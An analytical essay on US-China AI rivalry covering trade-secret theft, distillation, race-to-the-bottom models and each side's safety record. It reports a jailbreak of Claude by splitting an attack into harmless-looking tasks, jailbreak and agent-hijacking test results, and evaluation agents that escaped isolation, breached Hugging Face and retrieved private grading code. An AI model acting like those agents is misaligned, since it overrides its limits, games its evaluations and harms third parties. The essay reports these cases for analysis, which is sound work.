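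While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent program backed by Shanghai's city government, promising to help China gain internationally competitive computing power.

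The FBI arrested Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice described the theft as "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China" in its announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

On August 20 the judge threw out Ding's convictions for espionage but let those for trade secret theft stand (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which was not enough to prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing the remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company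 sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In January, an analyst could reasonably have taken the case as evidence that the Chinese state was trying to obtain American AI. Since August, it has been better evidence that China's industrial policy rewards people who bring technology home, whether or not anyone in government asked them to.

In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related entities. The law it used covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a major theft of trade secrets, so the sanctions do not show that Beijing directed Ding. The translated report from China Money Network calls what he stole "super intelligent trade secrets", apparently because American officials now use "superintelligence" for AI in general. A reader who did not know this could think that Ding had stolen the plans for a superintelligence,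 when he had taken designs for a data center.

### Is distillation espionage?

American companies have accused Chinese labs of copying on a much larger scale through distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to distill its models. Later that month Anthropic said that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

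China's foreign ministry called the White House accusation groundless. DeepSeek had answered earlier suspicions more specifically in a September 2025 *Nature* article. It said that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but that the company had not deliberately included such answers. That reply concerned an older model and does not address the accounts that Anthropic described.

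Outsiders cannot see Anthropic's customer records, so its figures are hard to check, and it competes with the companies it accused. Its use of the word "fraudulent" also does not establish distillation. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so even a Chinese programmer who only wants help with code has to disguise where the request comes from. Millions of similar questions aimed at one skill are much better evidence of distillation than a disguised location. By that standard, the case against MiniMax looks far stronger than the case against DeepSeek, whose 150,000 exchanges could include a lot of ordinary testing.

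Distillation gives a lab only a chatbot's answers, which the company sells to millions of other people, and not the code or the trained model. Those who call distillation espionage point out that the labs used false identities to take something valuable that its owner had refused to sell them. But a competitor that buys a car under a false name to take it apart has also deceived the seller, and few people would call that competitor a spy.

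The comparison fails if the questions are meant to extract something the company hides, such as the model's full reasoning. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind its finished answers, which is closer to taking a trade secret. Even so, distillation is mostly a breach of contract and unfair competition. It would become state espionage if a government ordered it or used the results for intelligence work, but nobody has published evidence of such an order. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report described what Chinese developers did but did not establish who wanted it done.

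Many Chinese readers also find the complaint hypocritical, because American labs trained their models on books and websites without asking most of the people who wrote them. This does not excuse the false accounts, but it helps explain why Washington's accusation of theft can sound like commercial jealousy in Beijing.

### Does a thief reveal that it is behind?

Countries seldom steal technology they already have, so if Chinese companies copy American chips and models, they probably cannot yet build equally good ones. Each exposed theft should therefore make Americans less afraid that China is about to reach AGI first. Evidence of distillation should be especially reassuring, because a lab that trains its model on a rival's answers will find it hard to get far ahead of that rival.

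Exposed spying is evidence that a country is behind only if the spying was meant to help it catch up. The NSA, for example, monitors Chinese networks although American AI is ahead. The evidence also covers only the technology that was stolen. The files Ding stole concerned computing, where China is short of good hardware, so the theft is no evidence of how good Chinese algorithms are.

A country that steals technology can be both behind and in a hurry to catch up. Soviet agents copied American bomb designs in the 1940s because Soviet physicists were years behind, and from August 1945 the Soviet Union was running a crash program. The stolen designs helped it test a bomb in 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. Theft is therefore fairly good evidence that a rival is behind now, but poor evidence of how long it will stay behind or how hard it is trying to catch up.

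If theft is easy, the leader also gains less from racing, because its rival can copy the results. This gives the leader a good reason to fund security before faster development.

### Two cases with an uncertain purpose

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers got into a small number of the organizations. They told Claude that it was testing a client's defenses and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

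China's foreign ministry replied that Beijing opposes hacking. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical evidence they needed to check who was responsible. The targets are consistent with both monitoring and catching up, since spies could want a ministry's plans or a chemical company's processes. The disclosure doesn't connect the operation to AGI, but it does suggest that Chinese state hackers thought an American model was good enough to use even though its maker could watch them.

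The Nvidia inquiries are more recent, and much less about them is certain. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, resigned on November 12, 2026, during inquiries into a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The New York Times had reported that American intelligence agencies had determined she was passing information to Beijing. The Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Huang resigns amid spy affair row* (2026) noted that the news agency could not independently confirm the newspaper's reports. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegation groundless and a smear (Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO*, 2026).

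Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated Jensen Huang on November 23, the day after President Trump called for his return (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Attorney General Todd Blanche had said that month that the Justice Department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). *FBI investigating Alice Huang for foreign agent violations* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, describes where the inquiries stood on December 7.

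| Allegation | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | American agencies reportedly believe it; the Justice Department had reached no conclusion in November; Beijing denies it |
| She acted for a foreign government without registering | The FBI is investigating, according to a CBS News report |
| Jensen Huang or Nvidia broke the law | The Justice Department has found no evidence of it so far |
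| Megaspeed sent restricted Nvidia chips to China | A criminal investigation continues; Megaspeed has said there is no evidence of such exports |

The investigation of Megaspeed concerns smuggling and began before the scandal. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that American officials opened it in 2024 and that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Singapore's government stressed that its own inquiry into Alice Huang was not about espionage. The police there found no offense but warned her and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

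Jensen Huang denied sharing confidential information with her (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, 2026). He also told senators that officials had never warned him about possible ties to Chinese intelligence (DiMolfetta and Croxton, *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns*, 2026).

The official reassurance was weak when the board acted on it. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang, but Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the Justice Department had never formally investigated him. Without an investigation, the lack of evidence meant little. Blanche's similar statement on December 6 carries more weight because by then investigators had subpoenaed Nvidia and Congress had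 questioned its executives.

The suspicion can nevertheless change how people interpret earlier events. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had lobbied for looser limits on chip sales to China and won approval in January to sell the H200 there. An American who believes the spying allegation may now suspect that Beijing influenced that decision, even though Nvidia had wanted the sales for years for obvious commercial reasons.

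### What China accuses the United States of

Chinese officials make the same kinds of accusations. On October 19, 2025, the Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates China's standard time. By the ministry's account, the NSA began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to take data from employees' phones. In April 2023, the agency started using stolen passwords to enter the center's computers. Between August 2023 and June 2024, it used 42 hacking tools against the center's internal networks and tried to reach the ground-based timing system.

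The ministry said it had firm evidence. The American embassy did not address the accusation directly, but called China the most active cyber threat to American networks. No independent investigator has confirmed the ministry's account, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the NSA has run comparable operations in China, including one against Huawei.

Power grids, banks and communications networks depend on accurate time. A timing center holds few secrets about Chinese policy, so a Chinese analyst could easily infer that the intruders were preparing sabotage. American agencies reasoned the same way about Volt Typhoon, and the reasoning is equally sound in both cases if the facts are right. The attack on employees' phones is harder to interpret because it is also consistent with ordinary monitoring.

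In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip that could be used to track it or shut it down remotely. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors, and the regulator published no proof of one.

The fear did have a basis in American plans. A bill introduced in Congress that May would have required exported AI chips to report their location so that officials could catch smugglers. Its American supporters saw this as a way to enforce existing rules. But a Chinese company would have been buying hardware that sent its location to a foreign government, and the company could not easily have checked that the chip did nothing else. Chinese officials also had a commercial motive, since doubts about Nvidia's chips help Huawei sell its own.

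In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), his main concern was that deepfakes and influence operations would damage social stability. His next concern was hacking that makes it easier to collect sensitive and personal information. He did not mention human extinction. An American who assumes that China's security services mainly fear losing a race to AGI may be mirror-imaging, although a minister's published essay leaves out whatever the ministry wants to keep secret.

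### How exposure hardens views

The public learns of only a small, unrepresentative share of the spying that goes on. Suppose a government detects 100 intrusions, 90 for monitoring and 10 that look like preparation for sabotage. If it publicizes three of the monitoring cases and five of the others, suspected sabotage preparation makes up more than 60 percent of the cases the public knows about but only 10 percent of those detected. Governments have understandable reasons to be selective, because warnings about sabotage help companies defend themselves and most monitoring is not worth a diplomatic quarrel.

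Failures and reassuring discoveries stay secret. If an American agency broke into a Chinese lab and found no AGI program, it could not announce this without losing its access. The public learned of Rainer Rupp's reassuring reports from NATO headquarters only after the Cold War. Citizens and legislators who follow the news can therefore become more alarmed while the secret evidence becomes more reassuring.

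Officials with access to secrets can overreact too. In January 1950 the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to having passed American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. The next month, a Pentagon memorandum raised the possibility that the Soviet Union was already producing hydrogen bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for all-out development of an American hydrogen bomb, and President Truman approved it in March. The Soviet Union did not test its first thermonuclear device until August 1953. The Americans had found out what Fuchs knew, and some assumed that Soviet scientists had made the best possible use of it.

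Victims also respond by hiding more, which leaves both sides with less to read:

- American labs now conceal more of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic has cut off companies under Chinese ownership. Chinese analysts can learn less about American models as a result.
- Anthropic caught the operators of the 2025 campaign because they were using its servers. Hackers who run a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines avoid that risk, and American companies will not see what they ask it to do.
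- If Chinese companies replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, American officials lose the sales records that help them estimate China's computing power.

Each of these steps is sensible for the side taking it, but an analyst who forgets that a theft prompted a new secrecy rule can mistake the rule for a sign of a hidden program. Satellites cause less of this trouble because analysts can use them to count data centers without a break-in.

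Publicity also has benefits. It warns other potential victims and can deter a government that cares about its reputation. In Ding's case, a public trial also required prosecutors to prove their claims, and the claim of collusion with Beijing failed. None of the other accusations, American or Chinese, has had a comparable test. Some may be entirely true, but analysts should give untested accusations less weight than a court's findings, even when the accusations come from their own government.

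## Believing that the rival is careless about safety

Governments also try to judge how careful a rival's labs are, and a report of carelessness can alarm them as much as a stolen design. If Chinese labs take few precautions, an American official can argue that the United States must reach AGI first, because otherwise someone careless will. A Chinese official can make the same argument about American labs. The argument makes hurrying sound responsible and gives a reason to hurry even to a government with no wish to dominate.

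It works only if four things are true:

- The rival takes fewer precautions than one's own labs do.
- An accident in the rival's lab would harm people at home.
- Finishing first would prevent that accident.
- Hurrying would not cause an accident at home, or make the rival even less careful.

An accident could easily cross borders, because a model that escaped its developers' control would be on the same internet as everyone else. It is less clear that finishing first would prevent one. American labs usually finish first, and Chinese labs build similar systems some months later anyway. The winner could prevent a careless rival's version only if its lead let it stop the rival altogether. Chinese experts quoted by Chen made the related point that one side winning would not make shared risks disappear.

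Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger case for a lead in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He wrote that every month of lead would matter for safety and that the risks are greatest in a tight race. On this view, a lead is valuable because it gives the leader time to take precautions, but a leader that hurries to keep every month of its lead never uses that time.

People also disagree about how much safety precautions slow AI development. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the effect is too small to matter. If a country has ten times its rival's computing power and uses 1 percent of it for extra safety work, its advantage falls from 10 times to 9.9 times. A six-month pause, however, could erase the whole American lead.

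### A race in which teams can cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

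Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one leads the other by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower has two options:

- Let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
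- Overtake by cutting its own safety level to just below *s* − *d*, which is worth almost *s* − *d*.

The follower does better by overtaking if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as possible without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses *d*/*e* (or 1, if *d*/*e* is greater than 1). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *d*/*e*.

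| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Follower's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20% |

A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of the advantage a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent, even though neither team becomes more skilled. Doubling the lead would have the same effect.

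The follower's safety levels come from a later version of the model, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). The follower is less careful than the leader in both rows, even though the two teams have the same values, because taking less care is its only way to stay in contention. If the teams swapped positions, their safety levels would swap too. The model therefore predicts roughly the level of precaution seen in Chinese labs for any country that is behind, so evidence that those labs take fewer precautions does not show that Chinese developers care less.

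Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team correctly predicts the other's safety level, but the same arithmetic shows how a mistake would increase the risk of disaster. The leader can win with any safety level up to its lead plus the follower's safety level, which in the second row is 0.2 + 0.6, or 0.8. If the leader wrongly believes that the follower's level is only 0.2, it will cut its own to 0.4, and the chance of disaster will rise from 20 to 60 percent even though the follower's level is still 0.6.

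If the rival really is careless about safety, the leader is right to cut corners. Even a leader with no enmity toward the rival would rather win with a safety level of 0.4 than lose to a follower with a level of 0.2. But a government that cuts corners for this reason needs good evidence about the rival's precautions.

### When knowing more raises the danger

Better information about a rival's capability, as opposed to its precautions, can make the race more dangerous. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random from a range starting at 0.

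| Top of the range | Enmity | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 0% | 5% | 19% |

Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would make any difference, so they cut fewer. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. But the stronger team wins, so the winner will have cut corners only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are known, two strong teams that are nearly level will also cut corners, and this happens more often than both teams being weak.

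Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In their model, a state's chance of winning depends on the gap in performance and on how decisive the race is:

- Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m* × gap))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, rather than enmity, and *m* is decisiveness. With a performance gap of 0.2, the state ahead wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6, and 98 percent if *m* is 20.

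They found that letting both states see each other's capabilities makes the race safer than letting each see only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plotted, with an enmity of 0.9, the result reverses when *m* is about 6. Seeing each other's capabilities leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut corners if they learn they are close. When luck matters a lot, even close rivals gain too little from cutting corners to make it worthwhile, so the first effect is larger.

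Their historical cases fit this pattern, though they chose them as illustrations rather than as a test. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Accurate information would have calmed the United States in that case. It had the opposite effect in 1957, when Washington learned from the launch of Sputnik that it was a close second in space and hurried.

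The effect of publishing AI capability tests depends on how much a small lead is worth. If a lead of a few months would decide the contest, a test showing the two countries nearly level could make both less careful. Otherwise, such tests are probably helpful. Evidence about precautions is safer to share than evidence about capability, because a leader that learns its follower is careful can be more careful itself with less risk of being overtaken.

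Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Neither state then gets the full benefit of its own precautions, because the other may cause a disaster anyway. If the two contribute equally to the risk, neither knows its own capability, and enmity is 0.9, each may choose a safety level only 55 percent as high as it would if only the winner could cause a disaster. This version of the race is probably closer to reality, since American and Chinese labs both keep building powerful models whoever is ahead.

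*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model from the research group GovAI, gives a more hopeful result about the country that is behind. In the model, when rivals are only moderately hostile, that country does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

### Evidence about Chinese labs

The most damaging American evidence comes from CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents built on it were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Anthropic later tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and also found its safeguards easy to defeat.

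These large differences support the conclusion that some Chinese developers put less effort into preventing misuse. The official tests of Moonshot's Kimi models are weaker evidence of carelessness because they mainly measured what the models could do. None of this testing shows whether a lab could keep control of a system more capable than its staff, which is the part of safety that matters most in a race to AGI.

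Americans also cite the release of open weights, since users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers have defended the practice partly on safety grounds, arguing that security teams can inspect and modify open models for defensive work. Both effects are real, but the danger grows as models become better at attacking software, so a policy that was reasonable for DeepSeek's early models may be careless for its later ones.

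The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In July 2025 Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, while Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. No company in either country scored above a D for its plans to keep control of human-level AI. The institute acknowledged that its grades depended partly on self-regulation and disclosure, which are less common in China, where developers rely more on government rules. In the December edition the two Chinese companies scored about as well as Meta and xAI, so the gap within the United States was at least as wide as the gap between the weaker American labs and the Chinese ones.

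China does have safety frameworks:

- Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024.
- The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025.
- A national standards committee's revised governance framework of September 2025 covers the loss of human control over AI.

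All three commitments are voluntary, and a careless company could sign them as easily as a careful one. Results from tests for dangerous abilities, published before each release, would be better evidence of care.

China's binding rules have focused on what chatbots tell the public. One of the six risks in the state security minister's September essay was a threat to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). A Chinese lab could spend heavily on safety as Beijing defines it and still do badly on an American safety test.

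### Evidence about American labs

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

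OpenAI reported a second breach inside its own systems. On July 19 five agents, building on work by others, ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company over its safeguards.

The incident seriously weakens the argument that an American victory would be the safe outcome, because OpenAI is among the labs that score best on safety. It involved a real loss of control, while the tests of DeepSeek mostly concerned people misusing a model. But the incident became public because OpenAI disclosed it and outsiders could investigate. A similar accident at a Chinese lab might have stayed secret, so counting known incidents is not a fair way to compare the two countries.

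Chinese media have also relayed safety warnings from American AI insiders, so a Chinese official could conclude from public reports alone that the Americans are building something they may not be able to control. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a Global Times report, republished by Guangming Online in September, on three Anthropic researchers who warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had admitted that no lab had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning advanced AI.

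### Does the belief change what anyone does?

Some American labs' safety policies take competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic also said that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

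In February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had gone further and dropped its promise not to train models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy promised to delay development if the company both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Under this policy, the company resembles the model's leader, which can take precautions only because it is ahead.

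These policies are good evidence that a lab's view of its competitors affects its own precautions, but they offer little evidence about fear of China in particular, because an American competitor could trigger the clauses as easily as a Chinese one.

Officials talk about China more directly, though they seldom mention its safety record. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). President Trump dismissed calls to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". All three were worried about losing, and they would worry just as much if China were perfectly careful. Better Chinese safety practices would therefore remove only one of Washington's reasons for haste, and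 probably not the main one.

The Pentagon's January memorandum, which ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment, is stronger evidence of changed behavior because it set contract terms. But it too was about speed rather than Chinese carelessness. The Chinese press has mostly used American safety failures to criticize Washington and demand a larger role for China in setting the rules. It has much less often used them to call for a faster Chinese program.

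### The slowdown proposal as seen from Beijing

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the leading labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly endorsed the idea, which became known as "pace the frontier". If the labs were sincere, a Chinese reader might have seen this as restraint that makes a race less dangerous.

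But Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wanted action against smuggling, distillation and Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centers. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and quoted his prediction that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

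The reaction was hostile. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War' tactic* (2026) reported that a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that companies would not really slow down but wanted their rivals to do so "while they keep running". Qi's other experts argued that Amodei and the officials who opposed him both wanted to preserve American dominance. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, accused Americans of assuming that other countries would treat them the way Americans would treat other countries, in effect a charge of mirror-imaging.

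Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the same companies were still expanding their computing power, preparing new models and planning to sell shares to the public. This was a fair test of sincerity, because a company that calls for everyone to slow down gives up nothing until it delays a product of its own. In September, the labs had little evidence of their sincerity to offer.

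The Chinese critics were right that part of the plan was meant to hold China back, since Amodei had written as much, but wrong to conclude from this that the safety concerns were a pretext. Amodei could sincerely want a longer lead to use for precautions, as in Aschenbrenner's argument, and he acknowledged that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

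The chip controls in his plan may lengthen the lead, but they are also likely to increase enmity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the controls would make the race safer only if the lead grew proportionally more than the enmity. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4 and the chance of disaster stays at 60 percent.

The dispute also gave each side new evidence that the other was careless. Thorbecke noted in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) that Beijing had dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" because it saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. An American who hears only the dismissal may think that Beijing does not take the risks seriously. But Thorbecke also called the slogan "pace the frontier" an "incredibly hollow phrase" in The Straits Times, so a person could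 distrust the slogan and still take the danger seriously.

### *Qiushi* on an "intelligence explosion"

Two months later, on November 16, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning similar to the American ones. The article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), appeared under the name Qing Yuan and states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

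The Chinese phrase is looser than "intelligence explosion", the English term for AI building ever better AI. It uses 爆发, which can also mean an outburst or a sudden surge, while the technical term is usually translated as 智能爆炸. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), some Chinese readers took the phrase to mean only a burst of progress. The ambiguity matters less here than it does for the term AGI, because the rest of the sentence in which the phrase appears describes the danger plainly.

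According to the same post, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Qiushi* carries more weight than a university journal because Party officials read it for guidance. On November 27 its website repeated the warning in a shorter article, so the sentence was probably not an editor's slip. But the shorter article took its text from the original, so it is not independent evidence of what the leadership thinks.

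The warning is weak evidence of a change in policy. It is a single sentence in a long article that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and poor countries' lack of computing power. It could express the journal's own view. It appeared three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, where they agreed to pursue joint guardrails on AI, so the editors may have wanted to prepare readers for the talks or make a good impression abroad.

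As remedies, the article calls for keeping AI under human control at all times, setting red lines that developers may not cross, and creating systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response. It also calls for giving industry room to experiment, and it does not ask anyone to slow down. It recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It criticizes export controls and countries that put their own security above that of others.

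The passage mentions models escaping human constraints, which would fit the Hugging Face break-in, but it names no company or incident. It blames unnamed countries for the loss of trust but does not blame the United States for the danger.

Chinese labs are working toward the process the journal warned about. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Leading American labs are openly doing the same kind of work, though an American analyst could still cite these remarks as proof of Chinese recklessness. A rule requiring Chinese developers to test for loss of control before training such systems would be much better evidence that Beijing had accepted the warning than another article in *Qiushi*.

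## How American and Chinese race claims cite each other

American and Chinese writers can create a citation loop by citing each other's alarm as evidence of a threat. Suppose an American think tank cites Zhipu's hopes for a self-training model as proof that China is racing. A Chinese newspaper then reports the think tank's alarm as proof that Washington wants to hold China back, and a year later the think tank cites the newspaper's hostility as further evidence of a race. Both sides grow more confident, although nobody has learned anything new since Zhipu's first remark.

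The effect can be large. If analysts multiply the odds of a crash program by 1.5 in response to each report of the rival's alarm, an initial estimate of 5 percent will rise to about 29 percent after five reports.

### A test for a loop

An analyst can check for a loop in five steps:

- Write the claim down precisely. "China is racing" could mean that Chinese companies are competing for customers or that the state has a crash program.
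- Follow each citation back to the first person who saw, measured or heard something.
- Count the independent observations. Ten articles about one speech count as one.
- Ask whether the observed event was itself a response to the other side's claims.
- Compare the count with the level of confidence. If confidence has risen and the count has not, there is probably a loop.

The fourth step matters because talk of a race can cause real events that seem to confirm it. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek's R1 model. American export controls had led Nvidia to sell China a slower chip, the H800. DeepSeek trained a strong model on it, and American officials cited the result as a reason for more controls. Xinhua's website cited the same result as proof that the controls had failed and that sanctions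 only push Chinese companies to innovate. R1 was good evidence of DeepSeek's skill but poor evidence of what Beijing had planned before the controls, because any company that cannot buy the best chips has to learn to use worse ones.

A claim that fails the test may still be true. It is just no better supported than it was when someone first made it.

### From the Third Offset to "intelligentized" warfare

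In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what became known as the Third Offset strategy, a plan to preserve American military superiority with robotics, autonomous systems and other new technology. He justified it by pointing to Chinese and Russian military modernization. Robert Work, the deputy secretary who led the plan, said in December 2015 that China was already investing heavily in robotics and autonomy.

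Chinese officers studied the American plans closely. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 CNAS report, Elsa Kania traced much of their early thinking about AI to studying those plans and to their fear of falling a generation behind. They wrote more and more about "intelligentized" warfare (智能化战争), in which AI would become as central to fighting as computer networks already were. In its 2019 defense white paper, China said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon" and accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority".

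The idea then came back to Washington. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, with Work as vice chairman, wrote that China's military had embraced "intelligentized war". CNAS (2023) opened a study of military AI with how China's army expects the technology to change warfare. Chinese officers had developed their doctrine partly by reading about Work's own program, but an American reader could take it as independent confirmation of the danger he had described in 2015.

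The loop is only partial, because some of the evidence is independent. McFaul and colleagues collected thousands of AI contract notices, which record what the Chinese army tried to buy. The word "intelligentized" also extends an older Chinese sequence, from mechanized to "informatized" forces, so American plans were not its only source. Analysts should count the contracts as independent evidence and treat the doctrine mainly as evidence that Chinese officers follow American military planning.

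### The "Sputnik moment"

Americans use the term "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, for a foreign success that shocks a country into action. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. The New York Times reported in July 2017 that two professors who had advised the Chinese government considered the match a Sputnik moment for China. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, spread the comparison in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. The Chinese government also had other reasons to act, including the American AI reports of 2016.

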